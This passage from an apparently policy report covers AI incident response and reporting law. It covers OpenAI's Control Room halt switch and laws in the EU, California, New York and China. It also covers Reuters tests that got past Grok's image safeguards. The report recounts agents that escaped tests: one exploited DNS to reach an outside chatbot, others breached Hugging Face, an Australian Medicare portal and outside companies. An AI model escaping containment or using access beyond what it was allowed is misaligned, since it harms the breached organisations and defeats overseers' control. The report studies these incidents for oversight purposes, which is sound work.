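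The formula also leaves out unreported people who stop writing because they fear a report. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If fear of the police kept 1% of them away, 12,000 people a week would not see the crisis lines that ChatGPT offers. Some might turn to a friend or doctor instead, but nobody has good figures on how many. The risk is greatest if users believe that talking about suicide leads to the same report as threatening others, so a company should clearly state how its responses to the two differ.

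A moderately wider rule, like the one OpenAI adopted in 2026, therefore seems better than the old threshold or automatic reports. Outsiders could check how well it works if the company published how many users it refers to the police each year, how many it considers referring but doesn't, and how often the police find a real threat.

### Stopping a model within seconds

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a training task that involved searching. It exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added barriers in two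 independent layers.

Containment was slow even though detection was fast. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI had announced in August, staff should have stopped the job within about 50 minutes of the agent's first question, unless they had ruled out a real problem. A better switch would remove most of the delay if staff spent it finding the right programs and shutting them down, but would hardly help if they spent it deciding what to do.

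In November the company described such a switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether it still has permission.
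3. The software refuses the request.

The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time to save work. OpenAI is trying to bring this delay close to zero. Because the check happens where the model runs, it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

With a 35-second delay before a halt takes effect, an agent that completes a step every ten seconds will complete three more. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematical problem about fluids, and at that pace they would complete more than 30,000 steps in that time. Refusing further output also doesn't end a program that an agent has already started or retrieve data that it has sent out. Operators still need to cut network connections and cancel keys.

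If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests. This design is sensible for research, where a false stop wastes computing time, but with a bank's chatbot, every fault in the switch would cause an outage for customers. OpenAI uses separate measures to take down its customer-facing services, so the 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT.

Developers who stop work after an alert also need a condition for restarting it. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July, agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the autumn pause, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement-learning run. It is easier to set such a condition before a stop than under pressure to resume work.

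### Rollback, restriction or shutdown

Stopping a research run mainly delays the company's work. When customers depend on a service, stopping it can harm them too, so the operator should look for the least disruptive measure that reliably ends the harm that prompted the alert.

| Measure | When it works | What customers lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction: switch off one function, topic or group of users | Staff know where the fault is | That function | The same fault may exist elsewhere |
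| Rollback: restore the previous version | The fault began with an update | Improvements since then | The old version may have the same flaw, or an older one |
| Full shutdown | Harm is serious and staff can't locate the cause | The whole service | Customers may have no other way to get help |

A rollback can be slow. Removing the flattering version of GPT-4o took about a day. A rollback also does little against prompt injection, since the previous version probably follows hidden instructions too.

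The bank's chatbot handles about 2,000 conversations a day. If the bank shut it down and every conversation became a six-minute phone call, the bank would need 200 extra hours of staff time a day, or about 33 people. If the bank disabled only changes to contact details, and these made up 3% of conversations, it would get 60 extra calls a day, which one person could handle.

Some customers, such as one whose card has been stolen at night, can't wait for a telephone line, so the bank keeps a button for blocking cards that doesn't use the model. The employee on call can then shut down the chatbot while customers can still block their cards, and is less likely to hesitate. The bank also practises a shutdown twice a year, at a quiet hour, and records how long the chatbot takes to stop and whether the button still works.

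## Reporting incidents to the authorities

After containing an incident, an operator may have to report it to an authority within days, or within hours in China. Whether it must report depends on who built the system, what harm occurred and where, so an operator may have to report a death in one place but not in another.

A reporting rule specifies who must report, which events count, how soon the report is due, who receives it and what the public learns. Even a 24-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the rule's definition, though debates tend to focus on the deadline. The effect of a deadline also depends on when the reporting period starts. If a 15-day period begins only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company with poor monitoring may leave incidents unreported without missing a deadline.

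### The rules in December 2026

In the table, a provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and offers it under its own name. Frontier models are those trained with the most computing power.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, cybersecurity incident rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Network operators |
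| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of deception by a model | Essentially the same as California | Incidents that rank as "relatively major" or worse |
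| First report | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| Clock starts | When the provider or the system's user organisation becomes aware | When the provider learns that its model was involved | On discovery | On knowledge or reasonable belief | Not stated; probably on awareness |
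| Recipient | National authority or the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to the police or a similar authority | A new state office | Cyberspace Administration; for infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police |
| What becomes public | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Annual reports by the office | No duty to publish reports |
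| State of the law | Formally applies, but mostly without effect until December 2027 | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force since November 2025 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) delays those rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before December 2027. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will fall under them only if their design changes significantly.

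The authorities are not ready either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act by the summer, and only a few governments, including those of Ireland and Italy, had given the Commission a contact point. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a company that develops both the model and the system will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

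The postponement does not affect Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (general-purpose AI) sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider that has not signed has the same legal duty but no fixed deadline.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is much narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

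- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The California State Assembly puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

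New York uses essentially the same definition but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start once there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). An Illinois law with a 72-hour deadline also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

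China's rules apply to computer networks whether or not they use AI. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives a leak of more than a million citizens' personal data as an example of a reportable incident, so a prompt injection that stole customer records on that scale would qualify. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025), provincial officials must pass the worst cases on to the national level within an hour. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content they discover, but don't specify within how many hours.

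The table omits South Korea because its AI Basic Act doesn't appear to set a deadline for reporting individual incidents, although it requires developers of the largest systems to monitor and respond to incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only China and the EU as having reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025, half a year after South Korea passed its law.

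### A death after wrong dosing advice

Suppose an AI company that has signed the EU code offers a general chatbot, built on its own frontier model, in all of these places. On 20 October 2026 a man in Ireland asks the chatbot how to make up for missed doses of a heart medicine, and it recommends far too much. He dies on 2 November. On Monday 7 December his daughter sends the company a screenshot of the conversation.

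| Rule | Does a clock start? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the code | Yes, the first report is due on Thursday 17 December | A death in which the company can reasonably suspect its model's involvement |
| Article 73 | No | The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and a general chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses |
| EU medical-device law | Only if the chatbot is legally a medical device | Device makers must report a death within 10 days |
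| SB 53 | No | One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and nobody stole the model or lost control of it |
| RAISE Act | No | The law is not yet in force, and its definition would exclude the case anyway |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Probably not | The wrong answer did not damage a network or leak data |

California's 24-hour deadline doesn't help here, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If the chatbot gave the answer to users in China, a regulator there might treat it as harmful false information under the 2023 rules.

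If the company sold the chatbot as a dosing aid, it would probably be a medical device. Even after August 2028, Article 73 would then cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the death would still fall under medical-device law.

By 17 December, the company needs evidence for seven items in the code: when the incident began and ended, who was harmed and how, the chain of events, which model was involved, what material describes the model's role, what the company has done, and what it recommends the authorities do. The company can complete its root-cause analysis later.

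| Date | Due under the code | Evidence to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 December | Nothing | Copies of the conversation, model version, standing instructions and filter scores |
| Thursday 17 December | First report | The seven items, with a note of anything still unknown |
| Thursday 14 January 2027, then every four weeks | Update | Medical findings; tests of the same question; similar conversations |
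| 60 days after the company has resolved the incident | Final report | Root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed; related patterns, such as near misses |

The daughter wrote 48 days after the conversation. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, it has lost its best evidence and has only her screenshot, which doesn't show the standing instructions or whether a filter ran. The company can still report on time, because the code allows signatories to state what they don't know. It must then keep its documentation for at least five years.

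To investigate the cause, the company could ask the same version of the model the man's question 200 times. If six answers recommend a dangerous dose, the error rate is about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6%. The company should also search its remaining logs for other people who asked about missed doses, since some of them may still be following bad advice.

The company will also want to repair the fault at once. If Article 73 covers the system, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A company outside Article 73 should still save a copy of the faulty version before changing anything, so that the causes can be evaluated later.

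If the daughter had sent no screenshot, it would be less clear when the reporting period starts. Under the code, this period starts on the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the company could argue that it became aware only when staff found the conversation. It is safer to count from the Monday. A medical examiner may need weeks to establish the cause of death, and the code doesn't allow a company to wait for certainty once it has a reasonable suspicion.

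If a pharmacy had built the chatbot on the company's model, the company, not the pharmacy, would have a duty under Article 55, but the company might never hear of the death. Under the code, signatories should therefore make it easy for business customers and users to report incidents, and should also check press and police reports.

### What companies now decide for themselves

Most of the incidents caused by agents that escaped from tests in 2026 fell outside these definitions or were borderline cases, so companies decided for themselves whom to tell and when. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google took nearly two months to disclose this,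 and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Both Article 73 and the EU code deal with this problem by allowing an incomplete first report, so a company can warn those affected while it is still looking for the cause.

OpenAI was much quicker with the Hugging Face breach, which it disclosed publicly a day after linking it to its agents. It also reported the breach to the AI Office. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as RubyGems, although it was in contact with the office about it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this.

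The AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The original Euronews article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asks whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

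Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it, because it hurt nobody and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The code of practice is clearer for its signatories, since it explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches and covers a model's entire lifecycle. It would be simplest to write both points into the Act.

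These requirements would not have made OpenAI detect the breach sooner. The code's five days would have started when OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, on about 20 July, a week after the event, and ended on about 25 July. For Anthropic's January incident, which staff found in August, the five days would have started about seven months after the event. The code requires the first report to give the incident's start date, so an authority can see how long detection took, but it can't penalise that delay as late reporting.

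### How often companies have used these channels

There are almost no public figures on how many incidents are reported to the authorities. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to send the state legislature its first summary on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no earlier one. New York's reporting channel has not opened. In the EU, individual cases such as OpenAI's report on Hugging Face are known, but no total is known.

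The Californian summary may not reveal much. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain individual incident reports through records requests, and that companies may redact what they regard as trade secrets even in the versions that legislators see. A summary that lists no incidents could mean that no serious incidents happened, that companies failed to notice them, or that the definition excluded them. Fischer and Presta found no AI agent escape that clearly met the US definition. To distinguish these explanations, the state would also need to know about near misses.

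California and New York both let members of the public, as well as companies, report critical safety incidents. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, the Californian form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An outsider can often supply the date and description but may struggle to show that the event meets the definition.

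### Whether mandatory reporting is worth it

Supporters point to aviation and medicine, where reports from many airlines and hospitals have revealed dangers that none could have recognised alone. The Commission hopes for similar benefits from Article 73. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists the article's aims as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust.

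Aviation gives people who report their own mistakes more protection than the present AI laws do. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and those who report within ten days are generally spared penalties for unintentional violations. Under the AI laws, a company reports on its own product to an authority that may fine it. Companies may also under-report even when the law requires them to report, as doctors do with the side effects they see.

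Critics object first that nobody can say what caused a death. The number of deaths a company would have to report depends heavily on how the rule is worded, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in Europe, 0.3% of them die each year, and one in 100 of those who die asked it about a medicine in their last week. That makes 3,000 deaths a year after a medical question, or about eight a day, nearly all of them unrelated to the answer. If 2% of the answers were wrong, 60 of the deaths would have followed a wrong answer, and if the mistake fitted the cause of death in a tenth of those, the number would fall to six. A rule that covered every death after a conversation would overwhelm the authority with notices. The EU's test of a reasonably likely causal link would leave a manageable number, but the company can apply it only if it knows both the conversation and the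 cause of death.

Vague definitions make over-reporting more likely. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or unclear, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. A cautious lawyer may advise a company to report everything, particularly where the fines are high. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives the maximum fine for breaching the reporting duty as €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty in California as $1 million per violation, and in New York as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The US penalties are low enough that a large company might risk not reporting a doubtful case.

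Reports also expose companies to lawsuits, because a dated description of a fault is useful evidence for a plaintiff. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but plaintiffs can still use the facts in it. Lawmakers could borrow from aviation and protect companies that report promptly, but not those that conceal an incident. China already does something similar. According to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*, operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive lenient treatment or escape liability, while those that cause serious harm by concealing an incident face severe penalties.

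The objection about duplicate reports is well founded. If a prompt injection made a European bank's chatbot leak customer data, the bank might have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident. It might also have to tell its financial regulator within 24 hours, or sooner once it had classified the incident as major. Article 73 reduces the overlap by requiring some providers with equivalent duties elsewhere to report only breaches of fundamental rights, but the bank would still have to fill in several forms with different definitions.

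These objections justify improving the triggers and forms, but they are weak reasons to leave reporting to companies, as Australia's month of waiting shows. A short first notice takes a company little effort, and an affected organisation can use it to change passwords or search its own logs. Detailed reports could follow for the few cases that prove serious.

### Voluntary reporting and the OECD framework

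In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, intended to make reports from different countries comparable. Any government, company or database operator can adopt it. Its 29 criteria include the kind and severity of harm, who was affected, and the system and its task. Only some are mandatory, so a person who knows little about a system can still file a usable report. The framework doesn't require anyone to report and sets no deadline. The European Commission has sought to align its reporting template for Article 73 of the AI Act with the framework.

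A common format would help with the duplicate forms, but companies would still have to decide whether an event is worth reporting. They could partly address this by also recording near misses, which the EU code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, a chatbot may recommend a lethal dose to someone who checks with a pharmacist before taking it. No reporting deadline applies, even though the chatbot's fault is the same as if the person had died.

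*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that existing proposals for reporting systems pursue different and sometimes conflicting goals. A system for learning from mistakes needs candid reports, which people are more likely to write if they don't expect punishment, while a system for enforcing the law needs names and evidence. Governments could therefore run a confidential channel for near misses alongside the mandatory one, and require a named report only when someone has been harmed or an outside system has been breached.

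The bank can prepare for both by keeping one internal record for each incident at its top two severity levels. The record should list separately when the failure began, when the first alert came and when staff understood what had happened, because deadlines under different laws may run from different moments. It should also state which reporting duties the bank considered and why it decided that each did or did not apply. If an authority later asks why the bank didn't report an incident, the bank can show what staff knew when they made the decision.

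## How countries combine AI adoption with safety monitoring

The governments that require companies to report incidents also spend heavily on spreading AI. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU needed to invest €500 billion in computing power and its own leading models, with the money to come from private investors and the EU budget, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). Less than two weeks later, CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported a plan to invest €50 billion.

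| Government | Main means of promoting AI |
|---|---|
| EU | Money for computing power and European models; lighter rules for smaller companies |
| United States | Instructions to federal agencies to use more AI; few federal rules for developers |
| China | The AI Plus programme, which aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Zones with faster planning permission for data centres; more public computing power |
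| Japan | A promotion law and a national plan, with the government as an early user |
| South Korea | Support for data centres, training data and small companies, in the same Act that sets safety duties |
| India | Subsidised computing power, from a budget of about 104 billion rupees |
| Singapore | A 400% tax deduction on up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year |

The eight differ more in whom they require to monitor a deployed system, and in what happens to those who don't.

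| Government | Who must monitor | Does the duty bind? | Checks before or after release | Enforcer | Harms that come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful models; large platforms | Yes, but the high-risk part has little effect before December 2027 | Both | AI Office, national authorities, European Commission | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
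| United States | Federal agencies; some developers by promise or under state law | On agencies, yes; the federal accord with developers is voluntary | Both | Mostly the agencies themselves | Rights and safety in official decisions |
| China | Providers of generative AI to the public | Yes | Both | Cyberspace Administration | Illegal content and threats to social order |
| United Kingdom | Social platforms and search services | Yes, but not for every chatbot | Both | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Illegal content and harm to children |
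| Japan | Nobody in particular | No penalties | Mainly after | Cabinet Office | Crime, data leaks and violations of rights |
| South Korea | Developers of the largest models; operators of high-impact AI | Yes, with small fines that are still on hold | Both | Ministry of Science and ICT | Life, safety and basic rights |
| India | Online platforms | On platforms, yes | Mainly after | Ministry of Electronics and IT | Deepfakes and harm to women and children |
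| Singapore | No general duty | Mostly voluntary | Both, as advice | Sector regulators | Online harms and unreliable business systems |

Binding duties to monitor AI can carry weak penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess risks throughout the model's life and to monitor incidents. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 has no fines at all. Officials can study a case in which AI has violated someone's rights and then give guidance. A company may ignore that guidance, though doing so would hurt its reputation.

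India has no general AI law, but its rules for platforms are strict. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order and intimate images within two hours of a complaint. As with deadlines for incident reports, a platform can meet both without ever looking for such images, as long as few victims complain.

Singapore relies on detailed advice. Its January 2026 framework for AI agents recommends deploying them gradually and monitoring them continuously.

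### The EU's duty to monitor after sale

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, instead of just waiting for complaints. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Cobalt describes this as a continuing duty that needs permanent staff and money.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules but not the monitoring duty in Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore dates this duty from 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But like incident reporting under Article 73, the duty will have little effect until the postponed rules apply.

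The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. Instead, it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Lawmakers wanted providers to be able to fit the plan to their own organisation, which is sensible because a bank and a medical device maker need different measurements. The drawback is that the Act sets no minimum for coverage or recall, so a provider could file a well-presented plan for a monitor that misses most failures. The Commission could reduce this risk by using the template to request both figures and the number of cases they are based on.

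The invented bank's duty depends on the system. Software that decides who gets a loan is high-risk, unlike the bank's customer chatbot. So from December 2027, the loan software's provider would have to monitor it, and the bank would have to watch how it works and report problems to the provider.

The rules as written could allow strong enforcement. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and make a company keep its data. It can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

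The amendment already gives providers of image generators a reason to monitor misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers tools built for this purpose, as well as general systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards include correcting misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported. A provider of a general image generator that ignores such reports risks losing the right to sell it, whether or not the system is high-risk.

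### Federal agencies and the White House accord

The US Office of Management and Budget set monitoring rules for the government's own AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system.

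The same memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster. Each agency has a chief AI officer who can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risk or seriously hinder important work. The White House described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who promotes a system may also exempt it from monitoring. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office, so outsiders can count them. The memorandum exempts national-security systems.

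No comparable federal rule covers private companies. Instead, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

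Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Each company also hires its own auditor. The audits' value will depend on the terms that mattered for METR and Apollo Research, above all what the auditor can see and whether it can publish its conclusions. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

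### China's targets and provider duties

China's State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025, with targets for factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. Under the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also warn or cut off users who break the law and keep records of the action it takes. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

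TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from 2024, sets numerical limits on a model's refusals. Testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of those the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. On a second set of sensitive but harmless questions, it may refuse no more than 5%. The two limits work like a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate. Few other governments have published anything as specific.

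A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate, however. A model with a true refusal rate of only 93% would pass about one time in ten, and a provider allowed to repeat the test would eventually pass. The test also uses prepared questions, while attackers write their own.

The 2023 rules exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public in China. A factory that uses an agent to plan production is therefore exempt, although AI Plus encourages this kind of use. Other laws on data and workplace safety still apply, but the provider duties in the 2023 rules cover public chatbots much better than factory agents.

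### Grok's sexualised images

For a few weeks around New Year 2026, many governments faced the same chatbot failure. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available within his social network X. Users could reply to a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress the person or change the pose, and Grok posted the result in public.

#### How many images

The most common estimate, from the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok posted three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool sorted them, and staff checked those that seemed to show children. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, and 101 images appeared to show a child. Multiplying these figures by 230 to cover all 4.6 million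 images gives about three million sexualised images and 23,000 that appeared to show a child.

Because the sample is so large, chance would change the first figure by only about 30,000 either way. For children, the 95% interval is about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. "At least" is too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and not every sexualised image meets the legal definition.

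The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate more than sampling error does. The centre included images of people in swimwear and underwear. It did not see the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. The New York Times used a narrower definition and counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both totals exceed one million in less than two weeks, which is enough to judge the monitoring.

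This failure would have been easy to detect. If 65% of the images were sexualised, a random sample of ten would have included at least five such images about 90% of the time. The New York Times also found that Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days it studied, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days, a fourteenfold rise that would be visible on any traffic chart. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate puts Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million.

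Removal was also slow. On 15 January, a week after the sample period ended, 29% of the sexualised images of children that the CCDH had found were still online.

#### What xAI changed

On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* notes that similar functions remained available elsewhere, including on Grok's own website. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify but doesn't stop them from misusing the tools. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers.

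Reuters then tested the new limits. Nine reporters submitted photos of themselves and one another, often telling Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance, since a difference that large would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The safeguards often failed against people who tried to get past them, but the test did not measure how many such images ordinary users still made, which may have fallen sharply.

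In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform. Hosting old images is a separate failure from creating new ones, and a better filter on new requests doesn't remove images that are already there.

#### How governments responded

| Government | First steps in 2026 | Legal basis | Result by early December |
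|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 January: gives X 72 hours to report what it has done | Information technology law, which can end a platform's protection from liability | X blocked about 3,500 posts and closed more than 600 accounts |
| Indonesia | 10 January: blocks Grok | Rules for online services | Access restored on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia | 11 January: blocks Grok | Communications and Multimedia Act | Access restored on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
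| United Kingdom | 5 January: contacts X; 12 January: opens a case | Online Safety Act | Case open, no findings |
| EU | 26 January: opens a case | Digital Services Act | Case open, no decision |

The Philippines also blocked Grok for some days in January. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop producing such images. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X for improvements.

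The blocks came first because they needed little proof. Indonesia acted 12 days after the start of the CCDH's sample period. A block takes the service away from harmless users too, and anyone with software that disguises their location can get around it, but it can still put pressure on a company. X announced its wider restrictions four days after Indonesia's block, but also two days after the British case began and on the day California acted, so nobody can say which government had the most influence.

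The British regulator Ofcom responded quickly, but the law limited what it could investigate. RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. It opened an investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom concluded in February that it could examine how images spread on X but not how xAI's standalone chatbot made them, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* adds that many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the Act. The privacy regulator opened a separate investigation.

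As well as using X's documents, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March with their own accounts and devices, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports one concrete result, which concerned a different fault. Accounts that had not proved their age could view some pornography behind age checks, and X fixed this immediately. In October Ofcom dropped the child-safety duties from the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but after almost 11 months it had not issued even a provisional notice.

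The EU's case concerns what X did before release. Large platforms must assess the risks of their service every year, and again before adding a function with a critical effect on those risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X a low risk.

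An auditor who checks a risk assessment carefully will still miss any system the company left out of it. This coverage problem also affects the AI Act. The amended Act puts the AI Office in charge of AI built into very large platforms, but officials first look at the platform's own risk assessment. They could instead start from a list of every AI function on the platform and ask for the assessment of each one.

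The Commission's previous case against X took two years and ended in a €120 million fine for breaches of transparency rules, unrelated to Grok. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. In September 2026 the US Justice Department asked to support X's attempt to have the fine annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A large US company in a dispute with European regulators may therefore have the US government's support.

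### "Europe regulates, America innovates, China controls"

People often sum up the three largest AI powers this way. The Grok case fits the summary badly.

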